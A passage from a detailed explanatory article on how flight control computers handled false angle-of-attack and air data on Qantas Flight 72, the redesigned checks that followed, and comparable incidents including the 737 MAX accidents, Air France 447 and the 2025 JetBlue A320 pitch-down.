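Software tools may eventually do more of the search for such flaws. From 2001, Airbus and other European organisations worked on system models that a computer could use to derive failure scenarios. The ATSB doubted that such tools would have found this flaw, because they started from known types of failure and had mostly dealt with lasting faults, not ones that depended on timing. A tool might avoid that problem if it let one AOA input take any value at any moment and checked whether the working value stayed close to the other two. Engineers would not have to predict how the ADIRU might fail, but they would still have to choose the right property to check.

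The ATSB's broadest recommendation concerned design engineers and safety analysts. Their mistakes can also cause accidents, but investigators found very little research on their performance compared with the extensive research on pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff. Existing studies suggest that experienced designers often compare a problem with ones they have seen before, choose a solution and test it mentally, instead of weighing every option. Other research shows that people have particular difficulty noticing what is missing from someone else's work. These tendencies could help explain why engineers and reviewers accepted a fix for the test-flight problem without noticing that it created a new problem, but there is no direct evidence of how Airbus's staff reasoned in 1992.

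The ATSB formally classed this lack of research as a minor safety issue. Its *Limited evaluation of design process* states that none of the organisations associated with the investigation told the ATSB of any action in response. The ATSB lists the issue's owner as "All high capacity operators", meaning airlines, although the engineers in question work mainly for manufacturers.

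## What was changed, and other ways to check data before acting on it

In October 2008, Airbus issued crew procedures that relied on pilots to switch off a faulty ADIRU before its data could move the elevators. Airbus then changed the FCPC software so that preventing this no longer depended on the pilots, and Northrop Grumman, which made the ADIRU, changed how the unit tested its own output.

### The new AOA software

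Airbus first produced an interim software standard, P9A/M18A, which changed how the FCPCs monitored and filtered five kinds of ADIRU data, including AOA. All of Qantas's A330s had it by November 2009. Later standards for all A330s and A340s included the AOA changes and revised the processing of several other ADIRU values. The ATSB (2009) expected certification in mid to late 2010, but EASA certified the software during 2011 for every model except one, which was due in February 2012. Airbus planned to cancel the crew procedures once operators had fitted the new software.

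The revised software still averages AOA 1 and AOA 2, but it no longer has the 1.2-second memorisation period. According to the ATSB, Airbus added further checks on whether the three AOA values agree, and a monitor that detects inconsistency or oscillation in each one. If the monitor finds a problem, the FCPC rejects that ADR for the rest of the flight, and the flight warning system stops giving false stall warnings based on that ADR's data.

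Removing the memorisation period alone would have made the computers more vulnerable, because every spike would have entered the average. The repair therefore depends on the new checks, but the published description of them is short. The table shows how the old and new versions handle the two spikes of the first pitch-down.

| Stage | Original software | Revised software | Unpublished detail |
|---|---|---|---|
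| First spike begins | Holds 2.3° for 1.2 seconds | Compares the three values, with no 1.2-second hold | The size of disagreement that counts, and what the FCPC uses instead of AOA 1 |
| First spike ends | Still holds 2.3° | Has one departure and return to assess as possible oscillation | How many departures the monitor needs, and within what time |
| Second spike is present at 1.2 seconds | Accepts 26° without a check | Has no scheduled moment at which it must accept a new value | Whether two spikes are enough for rejection |
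| Later spikes | Keeps using ADR 1 | Rejects ADR 1 once the monitor detects a problem | How long this takes |

The working value should therefore stay close to 2.3°, but the published details are not enough to calculate it. According to the ATSB's safety issue page, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, false data from any one ADIRU no longer affects the algorithm. Airbus had believed the same about the original version, but for the new one it examined how the size, length and frequency of spikes, and other patterns of bad data, could affect the flightpath. It also reviewed the equivalent software on the A320 and A380.

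Confirming from service experience that the redesign works will take a long time. The original software produced one accident in 28 million flight hours, so several years without another would have been likely even if Airbus had changed nothing. The redesign also does not handle the case where two false values match.

### Changes inside the ADIRU

An ADIRU sends each value in a digital word with a label that identifies it as, for example, altitude or AOA. The ATSB concluded that many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor paired the value of one quantity with the label of another. The ADIRU checked that values were within range before this stage, so it sent the mislabelled ones as valid.

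Northrop Grumman first tried comparing the values and labels that the unit should have sent with those it actually sent. This would have addressed the fault directly, but in testing it slowed or otherwise impaired the unit's most frequent tasks. The company instead tightened an existing "wraparound" test, in which the unit reads back a dummy word from its own output:

- The test now registers a fault after two consecutive failures instead of three.
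- A fault on two of the output connections from the ADR or IR part now counts as serious. Previously, all of that part's connections had to fail.
- After a serious fault, the affected part stops transmitting.
- The part that is still working also reports the fault.

Stopping the data makes the fault much easier for the rest of the aircraft to handle. An FCPC can ignore a missing value, and the flight warning system could already produce a NAV ADR 1 FAULT message when ADR 1 stopped sending data.

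The ATSB thought the wraparound test had probably detected an air data problem on Flight 72 but had sent only a low-level maintenance message. This suggests that Northrop Grumman strengthened a relevant test. But the company never identified the exact fault and so could not reproduce it to test the change. The new version had passed its tests by October 2011, and certification was expected by the end of that year.

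### What each kind of check can catch

Designers can check a sensor value in several ways before a protection uses it. Each method relies on a different assumption about how sensors fail.

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among like sensors | One value that departs from the others | Two or more sensors that are wrong in the same way |
| Range limit | Values that the aircraft could never reach | False values that would be possible in other conditions |
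| Rate limit | Sudden jumps | Slow drift |
| Confirmation time | Brief disturbances | Errors that outlast the wait |
| Independent estimate | Errors in all the like sensors at once | Small errors, and faults in the data behind the estimate |

Voting among sensors works best when their faults are independent, but three vanes of the same design can ice up in the same conditions or receive the same faulty maintenance. Voting is also less effective once one sensor has been rejected, because if the remaining two disagree, a vote can't determine which is right.

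A fixed range has to include every angle that a healthy vane might measure, even in an extreme manoeuvre. The ADIRU's range was wide enough to include the 50.6° spikes. The FCPC's narrower limit of −10° to +30° would have excluded them if the computer had applied it before averaging, but the 16.9° and 5.6° spikes later in the flight would still have passed. A range that narrowed at high speed would catch more errors, but it would need a reliable airspeed, which the faulty ADIRU could not provide.

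A computer can limit the rate of change by either rejecting changes that are too fast to be real or slowing them down. The ADIRU sent a new AOA value 16 times a second, so a jump from 2.3° to 50.6° between two values is a change of more than 770° per second, which would easily be rejected. Slowing the change would still let part of the error through.

Flight 72 gives a rough idea of how much a rate limit alone would help. The earlier estimates put the FCPC's rate limit at about 16° per second and the protection threshold at about 4°. If the limit had applied throughout a 0.4-second spike, with no other check, the working value would have risen from 2.3° to 8.7°, not 26°. The nose-down functions would have been active for about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.8, but at 15° per second the elevators could still have moved almost 9° in that time. The pilots would have regained sidestick control much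 sooner, although the initial jolt might have been nearly as strong.

### Checking AOA against the aircraft's motion

An independent estimate uses the fact that AOA, pitch attitude and direction of travel are related. With the wings level and no vertical wind:

AOA ≈ pitch attitude − flightpath angle

The flightpath angle is the angle at which the aircraft is climbing or descending, and the computer can calculate it from vertical speed and forward speed. It is zero in level flight, so an aircraft in level cruise with its nose 2.3° above the horizon has an AOA of about 2.3°.

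If the AOA were 50.6° at that pitch attitude, the aircraft would have to be descending at an angle of 48.3°. At Flight 72's cruising speed of roughly 240 metres per second, it would lose about 35,000 ft per minute. Even the averaged value of 26° would require a descent of about 19,000 ft per minute. The aircraft was holding its altitude, so a computer could have identified either value as false from a single sample.

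This check would not suppress the protection in a real stall. If an aircraft has its nose 5° above the horizon but is descending at an angle of 15°, the estimate is 20°, which supports a high reading from the vanes.

Vertical wind limits the precision of this check. When an aircraft flies into rising air, the AOA increases before the pitch attitude or flightpath changes. A gust of 10 metres per second adds about 2.4° at 240 metres per second, and about 8° at an approach speed of 70 metres per second. The computer must allow for differences of this size, or it will reject correct data in turbulence. But in cruise the protection may begin less than 2° above the normal angle, so a false value of 5° could trigger it and still look like a gust. The check is therefore good at exposing large errors like those on Flight 72, but it can miss smaller ones that still trigger the protection.

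The pitch and vertical speed also have to come from a unit that is working properly. On Flight 72 the inertial part of ADIRU 1 was failing too, with spikes and slow oscillations in its output. The unit marked almost all of these values as invalid, so a check that relied on them would have had almost no valid data. Any values it did not mark could have made the comparison misleading. But ADIRUs 2 and 3 were working normally and sent their inertial data to the same FCPCs.

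The ATSB listed range checks, comparisons of pitch with AOA, and rate limits on the three AOA inputs as features that could have helped. It did not criticise Airbus for leaving them out, because every extra check uses computing capacity and may introduce a new fault.

*Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) proposes a way to make such estimates precise enough to handle the failure of more than one of three AOA or airspeed sensors. The method uses ground speed, pitch angle, pitch rate, acceleration and altitude. It does not rely on the other air data, which may be wrong for the same reason, or on a model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, which would add uncertainty.

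Moving horizon estimation repeatedly finds the aircraft motion, wind and sensor errors that best explain the last few moments of data. This helps to distinguish a gust from a sensor fault, but it works less well for airspeed because wind and a fault can affect the reading in the same way. A method that ignored every effect of wind would therefore also miss such a fault. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but lets smaller faults go undetected.

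*Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation for robust air data sensor fault* (2016) applies this approach to a set of test cases from RECONFIGURE, a European research project on flight control. The eight scenarios cover four manoeuvres, high and low altitudes and speeds, and wind in both directions. In every scenario with a fault, two of the three sensors fail together, for example by drifting, sticking, oscillating or shifting by a fixed amount. Airbus had considered this case too unlikely to design against.

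### The cost of waiting

Most checks become more reliable if the computer waits for more data, but a protection against stalling may not have time. If the AOA is rising steadily, the amount by which it passes the threshold during the wait is the rate of increase multiplied by the delay. These figures use two hypothetical rates:

| Delay | Example on the A330 | Extra AOA at 1° per second | Extra AOA at 5° per second |
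|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 s | One FCPC reading | 0.04° | 0.2° |
| 1 s | Time before an FCPC rejected an ADR | 1° | 5° |
| 1.2 s | Original memorisation period | 1.2° | 6° |
| 2 s | Confirmation of high AOA protection below 500 ft | 2° | 10° |

The delay matters little when an aircraft loses speed gradually. An aircraft slowing by 1 knot per second at 140 knots must increase its lift coefficient by about 1.4 per cent each second to stay level. At an AOA of 8°, this means the AOA rises by only about 0.1° per second, or 0.2° over a 2-second wait. In a sharp pull-up or a strong gust, the same wait could let the aircraft go from the threshold into a stall before the protection responds. The elevators then need more time to move, and the aircraft needs height to recover.

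The 2-second wait below 500 ft made a brief false reading less likely to push the aircraft towards the ground, but it also delayed the response to a real stall when there was little height in which to recover. At cruising altitude, the A330's protection acted immediately, although the aircraft had much more height in which to correct a mistake.

Limiting how fast the AOA value can change has a smaller drawback in many cases. If the true AOA rises by 8° at 20° per second, the rise takes 0.4 seconds, and a limit of 16° per second stretches it to 0.5 seconds. But the limit also applies when the value falls, which accounted for most of the time without pitch control in Flight 72's first pitch-down.

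An independent estimate can reduce the need to wait for more data. If one vane shows 50.6° while the other vanes and the aircraft's motion indicate about 2°, another second of data adds almost nothing. A delay is more useful when the readings differ by only a few degrees and a gust could explain the difference.

### The Boeing 737 MAX's enhanced AOA system

Boeing has developed an enhanced AOA system for the 737 MAX in response to the two fatal accidents of 2018 and 2019, to which false AOA values also contributed. The aircraft has only two AOA vanes, one on each side, so it cannot use a majority vote to find the faulty one.

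Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that compare a vane's behaviour with what should happen at certain points in a flight. For example, the vanes should briefly swing to a high angle as the aircraft leaves the ground, then read near zero once it has gained speed. A vane hit by a bird may swing to a very high angle and lose the electric current that heats it.

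If a monitor detects a fault, the system either stops the data from reaching other systems or substitutes a default value. It also shows the pilots an "AOA FAIL" alert that identifies the left or right vane. A separate switch lets them turn off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 MAX and the previous 737 generation. They say that one of the monitors would have caught every AOA sensor failure they found. This is useful evidence about past failures but weaker evidence about new ones, particularly if the engineers used the same events to design the monitors. Boeing does not give the number of failures or the rate of false alarms.

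The fault on Flight 72 began three hours after take-off. The angle-of-attack vane was working, but the unit that processed its signal produced false values. None of the three monitors that Boeing explains in detail appears suited to detecting such a fault, although one of the other two might be.

US law calls the required equipment a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system", and Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes it as a third source of AOA data. This suggests a calculated value that the aircraft could compare with the readings from its two vanes. Boeing describes the monitors but not how the aircraft would calculate this value, so it is hard to tell how independent it would be.

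The FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing expects to begin deliveries in 2027. Under the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the approval also started two deadlines for the other models. After one year, a new 737 MAX cannot receive its first airworthiness certificate without the enhanced system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings. After three years, nobody may operate any 737 MAX without them, but until then much of the fleet can keep flying with the older system. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* gives these dates as October 2027 and October 2029.

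### Safety filters that allow for sensor error

Research on runtime assurance deals with the same problem more generally. In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks another controller's commands and overrides any that would make the system unsafe. The other controller may be a person, conventional software or a program trained on data. Like the A330's envelope protection, the monitor needs accurate data about the system's state.

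One common method uses a control barrier function, written h. Its value is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The monitor changes the requested command as little as possible while preventing h from falling too quickly towards zero. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a margin for errors in the estimated state. Their condition for a safe command can be written as:

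ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(a + b‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h(x̂))

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u is the command and ḣ is the rate at which h would change. ε is the largest possible error in the estimate. The constants a and b reflect how strongly such an error could affect the calculation, and κ sets how fast the system may approach the boundary. The monitor needs no extra margin when ε is zero and a larger one as ε grows, especially for large commands.

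A simplified AOA protection shows the effect. Suppose that the limit is 4°, that the command directly sets how fast the AOA changes, and that the permitted rate in degrees per second equals the remaining margin in degrees. The condition then becomes:

permitted rate of AOA increase ≤ 4° − estimated AOA − ε

If the estimated AOA is 2.3° with no error, the AOA may rise by up to 1.7° per second. If the estimate could be wrong by 1°, the limit falls to 0.7° per second. If it could be wrong by 2°, the limit is −0.3° per second, so the monitor must lower the nose even though the aircraft may be in normal cruise. A larger allowance for sensor error protects better against an unnoticed stall but causes more unnecessary interventions.

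Dean and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues then used a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. They combined the condition with backup sets, which are regions from which the system can stay safe by following a known backup controller. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends this idea to systems whose controls have limited strength. Its method guarantees the safety of the true state using only the estimated state and a bound on its error.

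According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), a system may have an ordinary barrier function but none that tolerates measurement error, and one that does becomes harder to find as the error grows. Some alternatives are always available, but they use fixed margins that can be too small. Others adjust the margins, but beyond a certain error they guarantee only that the system stays within a region larger than the original safe one.

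These guarantees also require the error to stay within ε. The working value on Flight 72 was about 24° too high, far more than any ε that would let an A330 cruise normally. A designer could use a small ε only if earlier checks reliably removed errors that large, and the checks in the original FCPC software did not.

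## Other flights in which flight controls acted on false data or withdrew protection

The ATSB knew of only one A330 or A340 that had pitched down because of a single faulty ADIRU, but flight controls on other aircraft have also acted on false data. The closest cases involve a Boeing 777, an Airbus A321 and two Boeing 737 MAXs. On another A330, Air France Flight 447, the computers detected unreliable data and withdrew stall protection, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. In October 2025 an A320 pitched down in cruise. Investigators have not yet established why, but the suspected fault is in a flight control computer rather than a sensor.

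### Malaysia Airlines 124: a failed sensor returned to use

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), the crew saw a low-airspeed message as they passed 38,000 ft. The captain's display then showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed, a contradiction much like the one in Flight 72's warnings. The nose rose and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 ft. During the climb its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stick shaker activated.

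The false data was acceleration, which the 777's flight computers and autopilot use to control pitch. The 777 has one main ADIRU, rather than three separate ones, with spare sensors inside it, including six accelerometers. If one accelerometer fails, the unit can continue with the others. Number 5 had failed in June 2001, and the software had stopped using it. The airline flew the aircraft in this condition for another four years because the design did not require a repair after one accelerometer failed.

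When accelerometer 6 failed during the climb, the software excluded it but began using number 5 again. Defense Daily's *Fault Tolerance Versus Fault Containment* explains that the designers had expected a failed accelerometer to read zero. Number 5 instead produced high, erratic values, which the unit passed on as good data. The article also calls it lucky that the aircraft's separate backup unit was working.

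The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. According to *Malaysia Airlines 777 Perth?*, a summary of the investigation on a pilots' forum, the automatic throttle then added thrust, so he pulled the levers back to idle. The aircraft pitched up again and climbed 2,000 ft. He then tried both autopilots, but each made the aircraft bank and lower its nose, so he flew it manually back to Perth. Nobody was hurt.

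The FAA's emergency directive, quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*, required operators to replace the ADIRU's software. The directive gives the altitude at the start of the event as 36,000 ft rather than the ATSB's 38,000 ft, but its figures for how high the aircraft climbed and how slow it became match the ATSB's.

This case resembles Flight 72, although the two aircraft pitched in opposite directions. On both aircraft, the software had already recognised the source of bad data. The 777's ADIRU had excluded accelerometer 5 for four years, and the A330's computers had stopped using AOA 1 for 1.2 seconds. Each system then started using the bad data again when it changed state, without checking whether the data had become reliable. Testing each failure separately would have missed both flaws, because they depended on the order of events.

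The pilots had more control on the 777 than on Flight 72, where the sidestick had no effect until the command ended. The 777's captain could counter the pitch-up with the control column, although the aircraft did not respond quite as he expected.

### Lufthansa 1829: two stuck vanes that agreed

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* gives the times from the flight data recorder. At 07:56, eight minutes after departure, the first AOA sensor stuck at 4.2°, and a minute later the second stuck at 4.6°. The crew noticed nothing until about 08:03, when the captain saw the markings for high AOA protection rising on his speed scale.

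A reading of 4.2° is normal in a climb, so no range check would have rejected it. It was also close to the other stuck reading, and the security firm Pen Test Partners says the aircraft's voting algorithm therefore discarded the third sensor, the only correct one. Airbus had judged this combination of failures extremely unlikely on the A330.

The stuck values became dangerous because the AOA threshold for the protection falls as Mach number rises. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the threshold dropped below the two stuck readings, which did not change with the aircraft's true AOA. The computers then responded as if the aircraft were approaching a stall.

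Lowering the nose could not reduce a reading that was stuck, so the command continued. Descending also tends to speed an aircraft up, which raises its Mach number and lowers the threshold further. The pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot* quotes a warning to operators that, in the worst case, even holding the sidestick fully back could not stop the nose-down movement.

The aircraft lost about 4,000 ft. According to an interim report by BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the crew stopped the descent after about a minute, near 27,000 ft. According to a summary of the report, BFU (2015), the protection stayed active despite normal sidestick inputs until the crew switched off two of the three ADRs, which put the aircraft into alternate law. Both accounts can be true if the pilots first levelled the aircraft by pulling back against the protection and then disabled it.

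On Flight 72, switching off one ADR would have removed the false data and left the protection working. The Lufthansa crew could not do this as easily because the computers had rejected the one good sensor, so they had to disable the protection itself. This worked, and the aircraft reached Munich safely, but it depended on the pilots working out that two sensors had failed.

Within five weeks, regulators issued an emergency directive that told crews to keep one ADR on and switch off the other two if they could not stop such a pitch-down. EASA's *Navigation* (2015) replaced that directive and required new AOA sensors on the A320 family. It also replaced directives from December 2012 and February 2013, so EASA had been concerned about the sensors well before the Lufthansa flight.

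On 27 November 2008, seven weeks after Flight 72, another A320 crashed during a check flight from Perpignan in France. An XL Airways Germany crew was flying the leased aircraft before the airline returned it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation account, two of its AOA vanes stopped moving at about 32,000 ft because water from a rinse three days earlier had frozen inside the sensors. The pilots later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to see the stall protection work. It did not activate because the frozen vanes still indicated a low, safe angle, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea. All seven people on board died.

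In both events, which happened within six years on one aircraft family, two vanes failed together. This shows the weakness of multiplying the failure rates of single units, which assumes that they fail independently. The two events do not disprove Airbus's probability for the A330, which has different sensors and computers.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: one vane and a repeated command

The two 737 MAX accidents killed far more people than any of the flights above. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

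The 737 MAX's control column moves the elevators through cables and hydraulic power rather than fly-by-wire, and the aircraft has no general envelope protection like the A330's. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose easier to raise at high AOA than certification rules allowed. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when AOA was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying manually.

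MCAS used AOA from only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time and did not check it against the other, so a single false reading could move the stabiliser. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane's reading was about 21° too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that a repair shop had set up the replacement sensor incorrectly and that the engineers who installed it had probably not tested it properly.

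On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after take-off, while the right one was about 15°. The Ethiopian authorities blamed the jump on an electrical fault in the aircraft, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the evidence pointed to a bird striking the vane.

A range check could have caught the Ethiopian reading, because no airliner flies at an angle of attack of 74.5° just after take-off. It would have been much less reliable against a constant error of 21°, which can produce a believable value. Comparing the two vanes would have exposed both errors, and MCAS could then have stayed off. Two sensors were enough for this because the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS.

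Each activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5° at about 0.27° per second:

2.5° / 0.27° per second ≈ 9.3 seconds

MCAS moved the stabiliser slowly compared with the A330's elevators, which moved 10° in under a second, but the stabiliser is a much larger surface and stays where the motor leaves it. The pilots could stop MCAS and reverse its movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again if the AOA reading was still high. The 2.5° limit therefore applied to each activation, not to the total movement.

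Boeing originally planned a limit of 0.6° but raised it when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement within a few seconds and correct it. It did not fully account for repeated activations or for the other alerts that the same false AOA value would cause.

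On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back cut off automatic nose-down trim. Boeing removed this cutoff for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could then stop MCAS permanently only by using a pair of cutout switches between them, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. After that, they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from a third pilot on the flight deck, they switched off the electric trim and reached Jakarta. The next crew did not identify the problem. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The nose dropped further with each activation, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off. Boeing had not described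 MCAS in the flight manual. The false AOA value had also triggered the stick shaker continuously and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree.

The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first accident. They used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. Recorded trim movements indicate that they restored electric power and briefly trimmed the nose up. MCAS activated again about 5 seconds later, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

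Flight 72 and the two MAX flights are often compared because each involved a nose-down command and false AOA data from one source. The A330 was considerably better protected because it compared data from several sensors, although the false values on Flight 72 got past that check. The MAX made no such comparison. However, the MAX's pilots could always move the controls against MCAS, while the captain of Flight 72 temporarily could not override the nose-down command. Both MAX flights still crashed, because a constant false reading kept reactivating MCAS and each correction lasted only a few seconds.

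Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both vanes, activate only once for each high-AOA event, and never move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counteract with the column. Each change addressed a separate problem, so if one safeguard failed, the other two would remain.

### Air France 447: protection withdrawn

Eight months after Flight 72, another A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. This accident also followed bad air data, but the flight control computers handled the data very differently from those on Flight 72.

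On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 ft when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure the air pressure from which an ADIRU computes airspeed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the airspeed readings became inconsistent and were wrong for about a minute at most. The FCPCs detected the problem, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft changed to alternate law without high AOA protection.

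The change made sense even though the AOA vanes were still working, because high AOA protection uses a threshold that varies with Mach number and therefore needs a reliable speed. If a computer had kept the protection active with a badly wrong speed, it might have pushed the nose down for no reason, as the Lufthansa A321's computers did.

The pilots could have held the existing pitch and engine power until the readings recovered, but the pilot flying pulled back, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 ft and stalled. In normal law, with correct data, high AOA protection would probably have prevented the stall. But the aircraft was in alternate law, which let him pull it beyond the critical angle, and the automatic trim helped to hold it there by moving the stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

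The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but nobody on the flight deck mentioned a stall. It then stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the aircraft's systems treated AOA as invalid below that speed. The warning returned when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, so the correct action could seem to be setting off the alarm. Flight 72's systems had accepted a false angle of 50.6° as valid, whereas the systems on this flight at times marked a real angle above 35° as invalid because the designers had not expected an airliner to fly that slowly.

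The shared aircraft type led to speculation that the same fault had caused both accidents. The ATSB (2009) rejected the comparison on three technical grounds:

- The two aircraft had different models of ADIRU from different manufacturers.
- Air France 447 had sent maintenance messages about inconsistent airspeeds, and Flight 72 had not. The order and pattern of the other messages also differed.
- The pitot probes were different models from different manufacturers.

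The ATSB wrote this when the flight recorders from Air France 447 were still on the seabed, so it had only the automatic messages. Searchers recovered the recorders in May 2011, and the BEA's final report of 2012 described blocked pitot probes followed by a stall. That sequence does not resemble the data spikes from ADIRU 1. The accidents are related only in that both exposed the choice between using doubtful data and giving up a function that needs it.

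Air France 447 shows that switching to alternate law can be dangerous. The switch prevents the computers from acting on false data, but it also removes protections when the crew may be confused and their instruments wrong. On Flight 72 the change of law reduced the second pitch-down. That flight differed from Air France 447 in that the captain had good readings on the first officer's side and clearly understood what he needed to do.

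### JetBlue 1230: the pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 ft in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. According to NTSB Reports (2025), a private website that reproduces the NTSB's records, the aircraft lost about 100 ft. Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

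BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the movement lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it. On Flight 72, by contrast, the autopilot had already disconnected, and the captain's corrections had no immediate effect.

The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the elevators and ailerons on the A320 family. ELAC 2 normally drives the elevators, and ELAC 1 can take over if it fails. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes JetBlue's report to the FAA, which says that the airline's technical staff had used the flight data recorder to identify ELAC 2 as the cause. The cockpit had shown a pitch fault in that computer. JetBlue replaced it, and the system then passed its tests.

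Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the event had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The Air Current, an aviation news outlet that had seen Airbus's alert to airlines, identified the vulnerable combination as a type of computer called ELAC B with software version L104.

Before the next flight, airlines had to restore the earlier software on the affected computers or fit computers that already had it. Airbus estimated this would take three hours. EASA and the FAA made the change mandatory the same day. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification, according to Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applies to 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, but only about 550 of them needed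 new software or hardware.

The A330 fleet had waited about three years for a complete correction after Flight 72. That correction took longer partly because the A330's flaw was in its original design, so no earlier version was free of it and Airbus had to write and test a new one. For the A320, the previous version, L103+, was already certified and in use.

### What investigators have established

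The NTSB lists the investigation as ongoing and has not published a probable cause. The evidence so far supports some parts of the explanation much better than others.

The pitch-down, the injuries and the loss of height are well established. JetBlue concluded that ELAC 2 was responsible. The evidence is fairly strong because it comes from recorded data, but the diagnosis is still the airline's own. NTSB investigators watched the manufacturer, Thales, examine both ELACs in France but have not published the findings.

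The evidence that the L104 software contributed is weaker. It comes from a preliminary assessment by Airbus, which the NTSB describes as raising a concern about the software's design. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), a directive of 8 July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the ELAC only a "possible contributing factor". Regulators considered the risk serious enough to keep the software out of the affected aircraft, but they could decide that without knowing what had happened on the JetBlue flight.

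Solar radiation remains Airbus's explanation, but the company's public statement says only that radiation may have this effect, without confirming that it did on 30 October. Neither the NTSB's record nor EASA's July 2026 directive mentions radiation.

Some evidence also suggests that the Sun was not the source. A particle that strikes a memory chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, without damaging the chip. Bursts of protons from the Sun make this more likely, but SIDC, a solar data centre in Belgium, notes that no such burst was in progress in late October. It reports that most specialists therefore think a cosmic ray, a high-energy particle from outside the solar system, was the more likely cause. The Australian nuclear science agency ANSTO says that cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce hundreds of times more secondary particles at cruising altitude than at sea level.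 Redundancy and error-correcting codes catch most of the errors these particles cause.

Airbus's repair should work whether a solar storm or cosmic rays changed the bit, if the older software tolerates a changed bit from either cause. The cause does matter for judging the risk, because airlines can watch for solar storms but cosmic rays arrive all the time. Waiting for quiet solar weather would therefore not have made the L104 software safe.

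According to the BEA's notice, the pitch-down likely occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. Radiation could still have been involved. It could have changed a bit in ELAC 2, causing a wrong command that ended with the changeover. Alternatively, the changeover itself could have caused the movement, whether or not radiation triggered the changeover.

Passengers have sued JetBlue and Airbus. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their complaint alleges that JetBlue already knew about sudden pitch changes during ELAC changeovers. That allegation is unproven. The passengers' lawyers point out that French experts listed a changeover as the likely cause and did not mention solar radiation. But the BEA's notice is preliminary and repeats information from the US authorities, so it is not an independent French finding.

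### False data from outside the computer and from within it

The failures on the JetBlue flight and Flight 72 were in different places, which affects what can detect them and what a crew can do. The two events looked alike from the cabin. Researchers at the Surrey Space Centre called the JetBlue event "uncannily similar" to Flight 72 in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025). Particles may have played a part in both. The ATSB considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the fault in ADIRU 1 on Flight 72 but did not have enough evidence to say whether one had occurred.

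On Flight 72, the fault was in a unit that supplied data to every FCPC, so switching to another computer could not remove the false values.

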